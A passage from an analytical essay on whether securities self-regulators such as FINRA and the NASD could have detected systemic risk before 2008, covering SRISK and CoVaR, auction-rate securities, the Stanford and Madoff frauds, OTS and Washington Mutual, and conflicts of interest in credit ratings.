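If all the overnight lenders leave, the firm pays out its cash and must quickly raise another $50 million by selling securities. In a calm market, it might sell them at 5 percent below their normal value. It would then sell securities normally worth about $52.6 million, lose $2.6 million and survive. But if several similar firms are selling on the same morning, the discount might be 20 percent. The firm must then sell securities normally worth $62.5 million to raise $50 million. The $12.5 million loss is more than its capital, so it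 becomes insolvent.

Whether a firm passes inspection therefore depends on the discount the examiner assumes, and the right discount depends on what other firms are doing. All of these firms would pass a test that assumed a 5 percent discount, but each would fail if they all had to sell at once.

At a 20 percent discount, the firm becomes insolvent once lenders withdraw more than $50 million, so a lender who expects the others to withdraw that much should withdraw first. The belief that the firm will fail can therefore cause it to fail. Wagner notes that depositors who watch one bank fail may also conclude that others are in trouble and run on them. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both depended on short-term lenders like these.

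A supervisor would need to know how much each firm must repay on each date, who its lenders are, what collateral they hold, and which other firms the same lenders fund. The borrower's treasury department knows the first three. A large lender, such as a money market fund, knows which firms it funds, and the banks that settle repos know about many lenders and borrowers. The supervisor would have to combine these records quickly. FINRA's monthly liquidity schedule is too infrequent for that and usually omits the lenders' names.

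Crockett's warning about steps that are prudent only for a single firm applies to runs too. A bank that hoards cash is safer, but it may get the cash by refusing to renew its loans to others.

### Can anyone measure systemic risk?

Since the crisis, economists have tried to express this kind of danger in a single number. One of the best-known measures is SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define as the capital that a firm would be expected to lack after a severe fall in the stock market. Its formula is:

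SRISK = *k* × *D* − (1 − *k*) × *W* × (1 − *L*)

Here *D* is the firm's debt and *W* is the market value of its shares. *L* is a statistical model's estimate of the fraction of that value the shares would lose if the whole market fell sharply. The variable *k* is the fraction of its assets that a prudent firm should hold as capital, which Brownlees and Engle set at 8 percent. SRISK is the capital the firm would need after such a fall minus the capital it would have left. The capital left would be the value of its shares, *W* × (1 − *L*), and its assets would be worth that amount plus *D*. The formula therefore multiplies the assets by *k* and subtracts the value of the shares.

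Suppose two firms each have $90 billion of debt and shares worth $10 billion. Both exceed the required 8 percent and would look the same to an examiner. The first firm's shares tend to fall heavily when the market does, so its *L* is 40 percent. Its SRISK is 0.08 × 90 − 0.92 × 10 × 0.60 = 1.68, a shortfall of $1.68 billion. The second firm's *L* is only 10 percent, which gives an SRISK of −1.08, a surplus of $1.08 billion. The results differ because SRISK takes into account how each firm is likely to fare when the others are also in trouble.

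Brownlees and Engle calculated SRISK for large American financial firms, using only the data available at each date. In the first quarter of 2005, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were already among the highest. The list is impressive, although they designed the measure knowing how the crisis had unfolded. It also left out Citigroup and the insurer AIG, which appeared to have enough capital until July 2007 but later became two of the largest contributors to total SRISK.

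SRISK was much worse at forecasting when the crisis would come. The total for all the firms stayed close to $100 billion from January 2005 to July 2007, while the mortgage boom peaked and began to collapse. It then quadrupled in about six months and reached roughly $800 billion in September 2008. Someone watching only the total would have had no warning before credit markets began to seize up, but more than a year's warning before Lehman's bankruptcy. Brownlees and Engle also found that increases in SRISK helped predict falls in industrial production and rises in unemployment up to a year ahead.

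SRISK is weak partly because it leaves out commitments that firms keep off their balance sheets. An analysis in FEDS Notes (2020), a Federal Reserve series, concluded that it generally understates the shortfall. A more basic problem is that it relies on share prices, which are high and steady during a boom. Liberty Street Economics (2011), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explained that risk seems low after a run of good news and that estimates jump only when something goes wrong. Rules based on such estimates would be lax in a boom and strict in a crisis, the reverse of what a supervisor wants.

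Adrian and Brunnermeier tried to solve this problem with a different measure, CoVaR. It is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular firm is in a given condition. The firm's contribution, written ΔCoVaR, is the system's value at risk when the firm is in distress minus its value at risk when the firm is having an ordinary week:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR (firm in distress) − CoVaR (firm in its median state)

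If the system's value at risk is 4 percent in a firm's ordinary weeks and 9 percent when the firm is in distress, the firm's ΔCoVaR is 5 percentage points. The measure shows that the two tend to be in trouble at the same time, but not that the firm causes the system's losses. To capture risks that build up unnoticed, Adrian and Brunnermeier also produced a forward-looking version based on features such as a firm's size, borrowing and reliance on short-term funding. Using data up to the end of 2006, it would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that firms showed in the crisis. No supervisor had it at the time, because the first version of their paper appeared on 5 September 2008, ten days before Lehman's bankruptcy.

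Even a well-designed measure of systemic risk may be too imprecise to justify action against a particular firm. In *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015) compared making every bank hold more capital with requiring it only of banks that a measure identifies as dangerous. They took the expected cost of crises as 2.64 percent of output a year and the cost of extra capital at all banks as 0.72 percent. They also assumed that a tenth of banks were dangerous, so extra capital at those banks alone would cost 0.072 percent. Targeting is then better only if the measure catches at least (2.64 − 0.72) ÷ (2.64 − 0.072), or about 75 percent, of the dangerous banks.

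Danielsson and his colleagues tested two measures on the 200 largest American financial firms, using data from 1974 to 2012. CoVaR caught 6 percent, and marginal expected shortfall, a short-term relative of the *L* in SRISK, caught 39 percent. These figures do not apply directly to SRISK, which also uses a firm's size and debt. The tests also required proof beyond reasonable doubt, which makes sense before a regulator imposes a costly rule on one bank but not its competitors. Much weaker evidence could be enough for a supervisor deciding only which firms to question first.

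The measures do better at that more modest task. *Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2024) tested several of them on American data from 1927 to 2023, though SRISK was available only from the 1960s. Firms with higher readings tended to have lower returns and more volatile shares in later periods of stress, and adding the readings to accounting data improved predictions of bank failures. Acharya and Brunnermeier helped to invent some of these measures, so they have a stake in the results. In a presentation of the work, Acharya and colleagues said the goal is "not to predict the next crisis" but to rank how vulnerable banks would be in one.

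An SRO could produce such a ranking without any new legal power. Calculating SRISK requires only published accounts and share prices, so FINRA could do it for the listed parent companies that it has no authority to inspect. But FINRA could not tell from a high reading which assets those companies had in common or who was lending to them overnight. For that, it would need their private records, or the help of a regulator that could demand them.

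## What did self-regulators see before the 2008 crisis?

Between 2004 and 2008 no securities SRO had a duty to look for systemic risk, but SRO examiners regularly visited firms where it was building up. Until the merger that created FINRA, NYSE Regulation, the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, led oversight of the finances of the brokers inside Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and other large Wall Street firms. The NASD covered thousands of smaller brokers.

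Some of these examiners checked whether brokers were solvent rather than looking for dishonest salesmen. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) describes a FINRA group, Risk Oversight, whose 140 examiners, most of them in New York, did this for about 500 of the largest and most complex brokers. Within the SROs, this group or its predecessors were probably the best placed to notice trouble at the big brokers.

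### Who supervised what

Most of the firms that mattered in the crisis were not brokers.

| Part of the system | Role in the crisis | Main supervisor before 2008 | Could the SROs examine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lenders | Made the loans that went bad | State regulators, or federal agencies if the lender was a bank | No |
| Brokers | Traded mortgage securities and borrowed against them overnight | NYSE Regulation and the NASD, under the SEC | Yes |
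| Parents of investment banks | Controlled each group's capital and borrowing | The SEC, through a voluntary programme | In part |
| Derivatives affiliates | Sold or bought protection against defaults on mortgage securities | Usually only the parent's supervisor, if it had one | No |
| Insurers | Guaranteed bonds, including mortgage securities | State regulators | No |
| Money market funds | Lent short-term cash to banks and brokers | The SEC | No |

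A single mortgage could involve most of these firms, but an SRO's examiner could question only the broker. A lender made the loan, a broker helped turn it into a security, an insurer guaranteed the security, and a money market fund lent the cash that paid for it.

FINRA's leaders gave much the same explanation. Mary Schapiro, its first chief executive, wrote the opening letter of FINRA's *2007 Year in Review and Annual Financial Report* after Bear Stearns had collapsed. She said that structural risks no longer affected one institution or sector at a time but spread instantly through the whole market. She also called it antiquated to treat financial products, and their regulators, as separate.

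This was a good description of systemic risk, but the remedy she proposed would protect customers in individual sales. She wanted every financial product to come with a qualified and licensed seller, honest advertising, a check that it suited the buyer, and full disclosure. Twenty banks could buy the same mortgage security under these rules and still all have to sell it at once.

Her successor, Richard Ketchum, came closer to identifying the problem in March 2009. In *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2009), he told senators that hedge funds were large enough to move markets when they sold, and that regulators needed to know the funds' positions in privately traded derivatives. He added that losses on derivatives could freeze a broker's funding even if another part of its group held the contracts. A broker's funding could therefore be at risk because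 of contracts that its own examiner had no right to investigate.

However, Ketchum spent much more of his testimony on investment advisers, who manage customers' money and whom FINRA did not regulate. He called the weaker supervision of advisers one of the most glaring gaps in the system. The SEC had examined fewer than 1,500 of more than 11,000 advisers in 2007, while FINRA carried out about 2,500 routine examinations a year among the nearly 4,900 brokers it regulated. He left it to Congress and the SEC to decide who should oversee advisers, but said FINRA was "uniquely positioned" to build a programme quickly.

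His facts were correct. But a regulator that blames a failure on its lack of authority, and then offers to take on more, has an obvious interest in having that explanation accepted. The kind of authority FINRA wanted also matters, because six months after Lehman's bankruptcy its priority was to examine another group of firms that deal with individual investors.

### Auction-rate securities

Mortgages are a poor test of whether a lack of authority explains what FINRA missed, because so much of the trouble lay outside its authority. Auction-rate securities are a better test, because the brokers that sold them, arranged the auctions and eventually abandoned the market were members of the SROs.

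An auction-rate security is usually a long-term bond whose interest rate changes at an auction every 7 to 35 days. Cities, public authorities and student lenders issued them to borrow for decades at the lower rates usual for short-term loans. Investors bought them because they paid slightly more than other places to keep cash. The market had grown to $330 billion by the end of 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Auction-Rate Securities*.

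At each auction, investors state how much of the issue they want to hold and the lowest interest rate they would accept. The auction agent accepts the lowest bids first until it has placed the whole issue, and all holders receive the rate of the last bid accepted. Suppose an issue is worth $100 million and investors bid for $40 million at 3.0 percent, $40 million at 3.2 percent and $30 million at 3.5 percent. The first two groups cover only $80 million, so the agent also needs bids from the third, and all holders receive 3.5 percent.

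If the third group stays away, bids cover only $80 million and the auction fails. Holders who wanted to sell must keep their bonds, and the rate moves to a level set in the contract, which can be very expensive for the borrower. The dealer running the auction can prevent this by bidding for the remaining $20 million itself. Dealers had no obligation to do this but often did, so an investor looking back at years of successful auctions could not easily tell how many had succeeded only because a dealer stepped in.

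Some warnings about auction-rate securities were public. In February 2005 PricewaterhouseCoopers and other large accounting firms said that companies should generally stop counting the securities as equivalent to cash. The head of a trade association for corporate treasurers replied that year that the risk of a failed auction was remote. In 2006 the SEC sanctioned 15 brokers for irregularities that included failing to disclose their own part in the auctions, but let them keep bidding if they disclosed it. Some analysts worried that the settlement would make dealers less willing to support auctions.

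Several auctions failed in August 2007, when the wider credit crisis began. Dealers then bought more and more of the securities to keep other auctions from failing, which used up their own funds just as funding became scarce. In February 2008 the main dealers stopped bidding and most auctions failed. A dealer with plenty of cash could have supported its auctions through a bad month, but all the dealers came under strain at the same time.

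The damage went beyond investors. Cities and public authorities had to pay much more interest as a recession was beginning to cut their revenues. Auction-rate securities financed about $80 billion of the $350 billion of student loans outstanding under one federal guarantee programme, and Congress quickly passed a law that let the Education Department provide capital to student lenders. This was a small event compared with the collapse that followed in September, but it was systemic because a failure in the financial system made it harder for people outside it to borrow.

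FINRA began to act on auction rate securities after the market for them had failed. Susan Merrill, FINRA's chief of enforcement, gave Congress the chronology in *Susan Merrill Testimony Concerning Auction Rate Securities Markets* (Merrill, 2008). In late February 2008, brokers' regular filings showed a rise in customer complaints. FINRA then asked more than 200 firms how much of the securities they and their customers held. On 31 March it published advice for investors, which it described as help for people holding "unexpectedly illiquid" securities. It also demanded information about sales practices from two dozen firms in the spring and more than a dozen others in August. By September it had opened nearly 50 inquiries and examined about 32 firms on site.

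*FINRA Settles ARS Complaint With Four Firms* reports that FINRA's first nine settlements over auction-rate securities imposed only $2.6 million in fines but returned more than $1.2 billion to customers. Most of the firms FINRA investigated had sold the securities without underwriting them or running the auctions. Merrill said FINRA wanted to avoid duplicating other regulators' work, since the SEC was already pursuing the large dealers. This division of labour was sensible for getting customers' money back, but it meant that FINRA's enforcement staff mostly examined firms that had not caused the market to close.

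FINRA's survey of 200 firms was a form of system-level supervision, because it asked many firms the same question and added up the answers. FINRA did this without any new legal power. It could have sent a similar survey in August 2007, when auctions first failed, or the NASD could have sent one in 2006. Also asking how many auctions would have failed without the dealer's own bid would have shown how fragile the market was.

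The NASD itself owned $862.2 million of auction-rate securities in July 2006 and $646.9 million at the end of that year. It sold them in early 2007, about a year before the market failed, and its trading portfolio contained none at the end of 2007. Columbia Journalism Review's *Bloomberg* (2009) called the exit "suspiciously well-timed". FINRA's accounts suggest a more ordinary reason. The NASD had raised about $1.6 billion by selling its interest in the NASDAQ stock market, and in July 2006 it created an investments office to move its money into a more diversified portfolio. The timing alone does not show that anyone foresaw the failure, but the NASD must have known about a product in which it had invested so much.

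Earlier intervention would have carried its own risk. Mondaq (2008) reports that on 6 March 2008 FINRA made brokers collect more margin from customers who held certain auction-rate securities, so those customers could borrow less against them. FINRA and the SEC also made brokers hold more capital against the securities. Both steps protected individual brokers but made the securities less attractive to hold when the market badly needed buyers, and Crockett had warned about steps of this kind. Raising the same requirements gradually in 2005 or 2006, while auctions still attracted bidders, might have shrunk the market without causing it to collapse.

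### The Stanford and Madoff frauds

Bernard Madoff confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Two months later, the SEC shut down Allen Stanford's investment business, which was also a Ponzi scheme. Critics of FINRA often cite both cases alongside the financial crisis, but they are evidence about detecting fraud, not systemic risk. An SRO exists to catch members that cheat their customers in this way, and it doesn't need a view of the whole financial system to do so.

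Stanford's brokerage firm in Houston sold certificates of deposit issued by a bank he owned in Antigua. Between 2003 and 2005 the NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources. One was an anonymous letter from September 2003, apparently written by an insider, that described a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst in Washington had learned in training that certificates of deposit are generally not securities, so he recorded that the NASD had no jurisdiction and sent the letter to the SEC. The NASD's Dallas office could see his database entry but not the letter, and nobody there read it until 2009.

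The lead examiner in the NASD's Dallas office became suspicious in 2005 because Stanford's bank paid the broker 3 percent of each deposit every year. In his experience, a referral earned $50 at most. That July the SEC's Fort Worth office sent the Dallas office a five-page letter explaining why the bank's stated investments could not have produced its returns. But an enforcement lawyer in Dallas believed that the bank's certificates of deposit were outside the NASD's jurisdiction, and the office cut its inquiry short. The case ended with a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising. The firm's customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004, and by February 2009 investors had put in about $7.2 billion.

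Bowsher and colleagues concluded that the NASD had more authority than its staff realised. Stanford was a director of the broker, so the staff could have questioned him. The NASD could also punish unethical conduct that did not involve securities, and the SEC had once upheld its decision to discipline a broker's employee for misusing a colleague's credit card. Ketchum (2011) said in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Committee on Financial Services* that, despite limits on its jurisdiction, FINRA "clearly could have done better".

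Madoff was harder to catch because FINRA received no tip about him and he ran his fraudulent advisory business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts. FINRA or the NASD had examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. In the last examination, in early 2007, one experienced examiner spent 78.5 hours on the firm. He found that it had understated its net capital of more than $543 million by $7,201.68.

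In September 2006 Madoff's firm registered with the SEC as an investment adviser, reporting 23 clients and $17 billion under management, while telling the NASD that it had no customers. The NASD ran the database that held this registration under a contract with the SEC, but few of its own examiners had access to it. That month the firm also began to report income from commissions, which was odd for a firm that claimed to trade only for itself. The new income was 23 percent of its revenue for the quarter, too little to be flagged by the NASD's screening software, whose rules dated from the mid-1990s and set the threshold for a new source of income at 25 percent.

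The examiner also received a copy of a cheque for $524,611 from Madoff's firm to Cohmad Securities, a small broker that found clients for the fraud. Madoff owned part of Cohmad, which worked from his offices. But the New York office assigned firms to examiners alphabetically, so one group examined Madoff's firm, filed under B for Bernard, and another examined Cohmad. The examiner of Madoff's firm had never heard of Cohmad. Cohmad's examiners knew that most of its income came from Madoff but did not ask for documents to support the payments.

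Irwin, Lane and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Regulation of the American Retail Securities Markets*, cite the Madoff and Stanford frauds in questioning whether self-regulation belongs in securities law at all. Three of the four worked for Pennsylvania's securities commission, a public agency that regulates alongside FINRA. The SEC missed both frauds despite having better information than the self-regulator, which weakens their argument. It had received complaints about Madoff and did not pass them on. Its inspector general found that its examiners never checked his claimed trades against an independent source, a step that would probably have exposed him (SEC, 2009). The SEC's Fort Worth office had known since 1997 that Stanford might be running a Ponzi scheme, according to InvestmentNews' *Ketchum on monitoring Stanford*.

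The frauds are also weak evidence about systemic risk. Madoff hid his accounts, whereas brokers openly recorded their mortgage securities in 2006, so examiners could have found those securities without uncovering a deception. How FINRA and the NASD handled information is more relevant. Bowsher and colleagues found that no single employee knew of all the warnings about Stanford, because no central database collected them. An organisation that could not connect two related firms in the same offices was poorly prepared to notice that many unrelated firms depended on the same lenders.

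Bowsher and colleagues were public governors of FINRA who interviewed only its current employees, so their inquiry was not independent. They also recommended that FINRA seek more authority, as Ketchum had. This makes their criticism of how FINRA used its existing authority more persuasive.

### The banks' own study of systemic risk

One private group did study dangers to the whole financial system, although it was not an SRO and could not make binding rules or inspect anyone. Twelve large banks and securities firms formed the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group in January 1999, a few months after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed while owing money to many of them. Gerald Corrigan, a Goldman Sachs executive who had once run the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led or jointly led the group's work for the next decade.

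Its first report, *Improving Counterparty Risk Management Practices* (June 1999), covered how firms assess their counterparties, the parties on the other side of their contracts. It advised firms to demand better information from borrowers such as hedge funds, and to estimate what they would lose if a counterparty failed and they had to sell its collateral in a falling market. To make this estimate, a firm had to consider other firms' behaviour, because the price of the collateral would depend on who else was selling. The group also suggested that firms voluntarily and confidentially share information about their largest exposures with regulators.

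The second report, *Toward Greater Financial Stability* (July 2005), appeared at the height of the housing boom. The group judged that the chance of a systemic shock was low and had fallen over time, but warned that one could do great damage. Its most urgent concern was credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Trading had grown faster than dealers could process the paperwork, leaving them with large backlogs of trades that the other side had not confirmed in writing. Some customers had also transferred their side of a contract without asking the dealer, which might then not know who owed it money.

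The Federal Reserve Bank of New York acted on this recommendation in September 2005, when it summoned 14 large dealers, and within about a year they had greatly reduced the backlog. The industry had identified a weakness that no single firm could fix, but a public authority had to make the competitors act together. Other recommendations depended on each firm's own judgement, and the losses of 2007 and 2008 showed that several large firms still did not understand their exposures. The group also had not identified mortgage lending as the likely source of the next crisis.

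The group published its third report, *Containing Systemic Risk*, on 6 August 2008, forty days before Lehman's bankruptcy. It recommended a central clearing house for credit default swaps, which would stand between buyers and sellers so that one dealer's failure would do less harm to the others. It also recommended stricter standards for selling complex securities, more realistic accounting for assets that banks kept off their balance sheets, and that large firms be able to calculate within hours how much any counterparty owed them. These were good proposals, and regulators later adopted versions of some of them, but firms could not put them in place before Lehman failed.

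The report did not warn that Lehman was close to failure or that investors might run from money market funds. Naming Lehman in a public report could have started a run, so the omission does not prove that the group was unaware of the danger. A supervisor could have given the same warning privately. But the group was not set up to discover such a danger, because it recommended good practice to its members and did not combine their confidential positions. Each bank could work out what Lehman owed it, but the group could not require banks to provide the figures needed to calculate the total.

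### How far does lack of authority excuse the SROs?

A regulator should not take the blame for failures at firms it had no right to examine, and much of what went wrong in 2008 happened at such firms. The NASD could not stop a mortgage lender from making bad loans, demand to see AIG's derivatives contracts or ask a money market fund whom it lent to.

The defence is weaker for the parent companies of brokers. Under its old Rule 304, the New York Stock Exchange claimed jurisdiction over any company that controlled a member firm, and over securities businesses under the same control as the member. After the merger, FINRA applied this rule only to firms that belonged to the Exchange, while its own rules mostly confined its authority to individuals. Bowsher and colleagues found that the Exchange Act would have allowed FINRA to extend Rule 304 to all its members. They found no reported case in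 which FINRA had tried to inspect a broker's affiliates or indirect owners.

FINRA's authority over a parent company served to enforce securities law and FINRA's own rules, not to judge whether the group was sound, so it did not extend to supervising Lehman as a whole. But a broker's ability to meet its capital requirement depended partly on its parent. The SROs therefore had a reason to ask more about the parent's finances than they did, and the limit on their reach was partly self-imposed.

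The defence is even weaker for overnight borrowing. Brokers borrowed heavily through repos, and the SROs could examine any broker's repos. FINRA's monthly liquidity schedule needed no new statutory purpose, so the NASD and NYSE Regulation could have proposed similar reports in 2004. The SEC would have had to approve them, and members would probably have complained about the cost, as they did later. Even with the reports, staff might have misread the figures, because heavy overnight borrowing looks harmless as long as lenders keep renewing it.

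The record differs sharply between auction-rate securities and the wider crisis.

| Condition | SROs and auction-rate securities | SROs and the wider crisis | The Policy Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | None for systemic risk | None for systemic risk | Chosen by its members |
| Reach | Strong, because the dealers and sellers were members | Weak beyond brokers | Voluntary |
| Data | Available on request, but FINRA asked only after the market failed | Partial for brokers, little for other firms | Not combined across firms |
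| Power to act | Strong over capital, margin and sales | Over brokers only | None |

The SROs had everything they needed to examine auction-rate securities except a mandate to do so, and they did not look until customers complained. This is the best evidence from the period that a duty to search matters, but it is only one case. FINRA was also less than seven months old when the market failed and was still merging two rulebooks and two sets of examiners. Even a mandate might not have been enough. The SEC studied the same auctions in 2006 and learned that dealers were propping some of them up, but it treated this as a disclosure failure.

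## Did funding by the industry weaken supervision?

The SEC also missed the fragility of the auctions, and Congress, not the brokers, controls its budget. Industry funding therefore can't fully explain what supervisors overlooked before 2008, but it may still have weakened supervision. A supervisor that answers to an industry may spend too little on dangers that mostly hurt outsiders, even if all its staff are honest. It may also treat firms leniently because it needs their fees.

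### Dangers that fall on outsiders

Suppose, using invented figures, that an SRO is considering a programme to monitor the whole financial system. The programme would cost $1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion crisis by 0.1 percentage points. Society would gain 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year, which is ten times the cost. But if the SRO's members would bear only 5 percent of the losses in a crisis, they would gain $0.5 billion a year from a programme that costs them $1 billion, so they would decline it.

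This can happen even if no member is greedy or dishonest. The members' share of the loss is small partly because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Lehman's shareholders lost nearly everything, but their losses were a small part of what the crisis cost the country. In this example, the programme would be worth its price to the members only if they bore at least 10 percent of the losses.

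A real SRO could also buy a smaller programme. Suppose the cheapest monitoring does the most good for each dollar.

| Yearly spending | Cut in the yearly chance of a crisis | Gain to society | Gain to members | Members' gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 0.04 points | $4 billion | $0.2 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| $0.3 billion | 0.06 points | $6 billion | $0.3 billion | 0 |
| $1 billion | 0.10 points | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

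The members would choose the $0.1 billion programme, while the largest would be best for society. We would therefore expect an industry to do some work on systemic risk but stop too early. The Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group fits this pattern fairly well. Its member banks paid for three reports on dangers to the whole system but did not pool their confidential positions, which would have cost them far more. Cost may not have been the only obstacle, since competitors have other reasons to keep their positions from each other.

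The argument depends much more on who decides how much to spend than on who pays. If Congress ordered the $1 billion programme and billed the industry for it, the members' reluctance would not matter. FINRA falls between that case and one in which the members decide. Public governors hold most of the votes on its board and could approve such a programme, but nothing requires them to, and $1 billion is more than two-thirds of FINRA's operating revenue for 2025.

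### Why an SRO might investigate too little

Economists have also asked how strictly an SRO would enforce its rules against fraud when the victims are its members' own customers. The best-known answer is in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005). In the paper's model, the SRO decides how often to investigate its members and how to punish those who cheat, and the members then compete for customers. Because the SRO tries to make its members as well off as possible, it investigates less often than customers would like.

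The reason is surprising, because the members don't gain by cheating. A simplified example shows the logic. A broker could steal $10,000 from a client. The SRO investigates with probability *p*, always discovers the truth, and takes both the stolen money and the broker's fee, *F*, from anyone it catches. An honest broker earns *F*. A dishonest one earns *F* + $10,000 if nobody investigates and nothing otherwise, which is (1 − *p*) × (*F* + $10,000) on average. Honesty therefore pays only if:

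*F* ≥ $10,000 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The fee must be at least $10,000 if the SRO investigates half of all cases, and at least $30,000 if it investigates a quarter. In the second case, a rival charging $15,000 would win no business, because clients would expect the rival to rob them. Rare investigations thus stop competition from lowering fees, and honest brokers keep the difference.

The government can change this by threatening to investigate members itself. The SRO then does just enough to keep the government out, so the government may never have to carry out the threat. The threat works even if the government investigates less efficiently than the SRO. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested the model in a laboratory experiment, with people playing the parts, and confirmed its predictions.

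The assumption that an SRO serves its members fits the NASD of the early 1990s better than it fits FINRA, whose board has a public majority. The threat must also be believable, and Peirce doubted that the SEC could credibly threaten to replace FINRA. In addition, a government can only threaten to do a job that it would otherwise do itself. Before 2008 no federal agency had the job of watching the whole financial system, so the securities SROs had no outside investigation of systemic risk to pre-empt.

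A later paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), found that an SRO's investigations can even leave customers worse off, because customers may do less to punish bad firms by taking their business elsewhere once an SRO is investigating. Senator Tom Coburn made a similar complaint about a government agency in 2010. He suggested that investors in the bank Washington Mutual would have been better off with no supervisor at all, because they took the agency's inaction as a sign that the bank was sound.

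### Washington Mutual and its supervisor

That supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the standard example of an agency that depended too heavily on one payer. Congress created it in 1989 to oversee thrifts, banks that hold mostly home loans, and voted to abolish it in 2010. OTS was part of the Treasury and the president appointed its director, so it was not an SRO. But it ran on fees from the thrifts, and Washington Mutual, the largest of them, paid at least $30 million a year between 2003 and 2008. This was 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations report that Coburn and Senator Carl Levin published in 2011.

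In 2005 Washington Mutual began shifting from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards riskier loans that it expected to be several times as profitable. Its main product let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so their debts grew. For 73 percent of these loans, the bank accepted the borrower's word about income without documents. By 2007 it had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers (Thorson (2010), in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*).

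OTS examiners saw much of this. They spent 17,285 hours on the bank in 2003 and more than 31,000 in 2007. Between 2004 and 2008 they recorded over 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and at Long Beach, its lender to borrowers with poor credit. Yet every year from 2001 to 2007 OTS gave the bank an overall rating of 2, meaning "fundamentally sound", on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, found this hard to understand given how often the same problems recurred.

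OTS staff did not discuss enforcement action against the bank, even among themselves, until 2008. That March they accepted a confidential promise of improvement from the bank's board, with no specific plans or deadlines. A stronger agreement followed in September, less than three weeks before the bank failed. After Lehman's bankruptcy, depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in eight days, and OTS closed the bank on 25 September. The bank had $307 billion in assets, and its failure was the largest bank failure in American history. JPMorgan Chase bought it, sparing the government's deposit insurance fund, which held only about $45 billion.

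There is some evidence that the fees mattered. In a 2007 email, the director of OTS called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent". Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, suggested that the bank's fees might partly explain why OTS was so reluctant to act. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put more weight on a habit of deferring to the bank's managers, on senior officials who didn't support their examiners, and on a readiness to excuse risky lending while it was profitable. It wrote only that conflicts of interest "may have" contributed.

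This caution seems right. In 2005 the lead examiner told his superiors that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" because the bank had not yet suffered real losses. An examiner paid from taxes could easily have felt the same way.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and was Washington Mutual's backup supervisor, also relied on money from banks, whose fees finance its insurance fund. Yet it pressed for tougher treatment of Washington Mutual, and OTS responded by refusing it access to data and loan files. If the bank failed at a loss, the FDIC's fund would have had to repay depositors, whereas OTS would mainly have lost a source of income. Reliance on bank money cannot explain why the two agencies behaved differently, but a plausible explanation is the difference in what they stood to lose.

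Whether the firms that pay a supervisor can leave it also matters. An American bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates, so a strict agency can lose revenue. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) notes that JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their main bank from a national charter to a state one and back again. FINRA faces less of this risk, because a broker that deals with the public has to belong to it. FINRA's income depends mainly on how well the industry as a whole does, which might make it reluctant to restrain a boom but gives it less reason to favour any one firm.

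### Credit ratings that the seller pays for

Credit rating agencies had a more direct conflict of interest, because a seller of securities could take its next deal to a competing agency. An agency could earn as much as $135,000 for rating a mortgage-backed security, or $750,000 for a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The agencies later downgraded to junk over 90 percent of the AAA ratings (the highest grade) they had given mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. All 75 of Long Beach's AAA securities from 2006 became junk.

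These figures show that the ratings were badly wrong, but not why. An honest agency would have had much the same record if it had built its model on the wrong assumption that house prices could not fall in most of the country at once. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* (2010) points out that the agencies rated many of the newer products by simulating their cash flows, a method prone to model errors.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the rating agency's own main model to separate bias from honest error. A CDO is a pool of bonds or loans divided into slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first, so the top slice can earn an AAA rating even if the pool is risky. The seller wants that top slice to be as large as possible. Suppose the model supports an AAA slice of $300 million in a $500 million pool, but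 the agency approves one of $375 million. Investors then buy $75 million of securities as AAA that the model would have rated lower.

Griffin and Tang found that the agency often made such adjustments, and that the usual reasons for departing from a model did not explain them well. The agency made the largest adjustments where the model had allowed the smallest AAA slices. Analysts seem to have been working towards a size that sellers expected, although the pattern alone can't prove it. CDOs that received larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, so the analysts had not spotted strengths that the model missed.

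Griffin and Tang's companion study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), compared two departments of one agency. The ratings department, which dealt with new business, made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored CDOs after their sale. Neither changes in the pools nor long gaps between the two departments' reports explained the difference. If the ratings department had followed the surveillance department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's main test. This is the most persuasive evidence that money influenced the ratings, because both departments had access to the same expertise but had different financial incentives.

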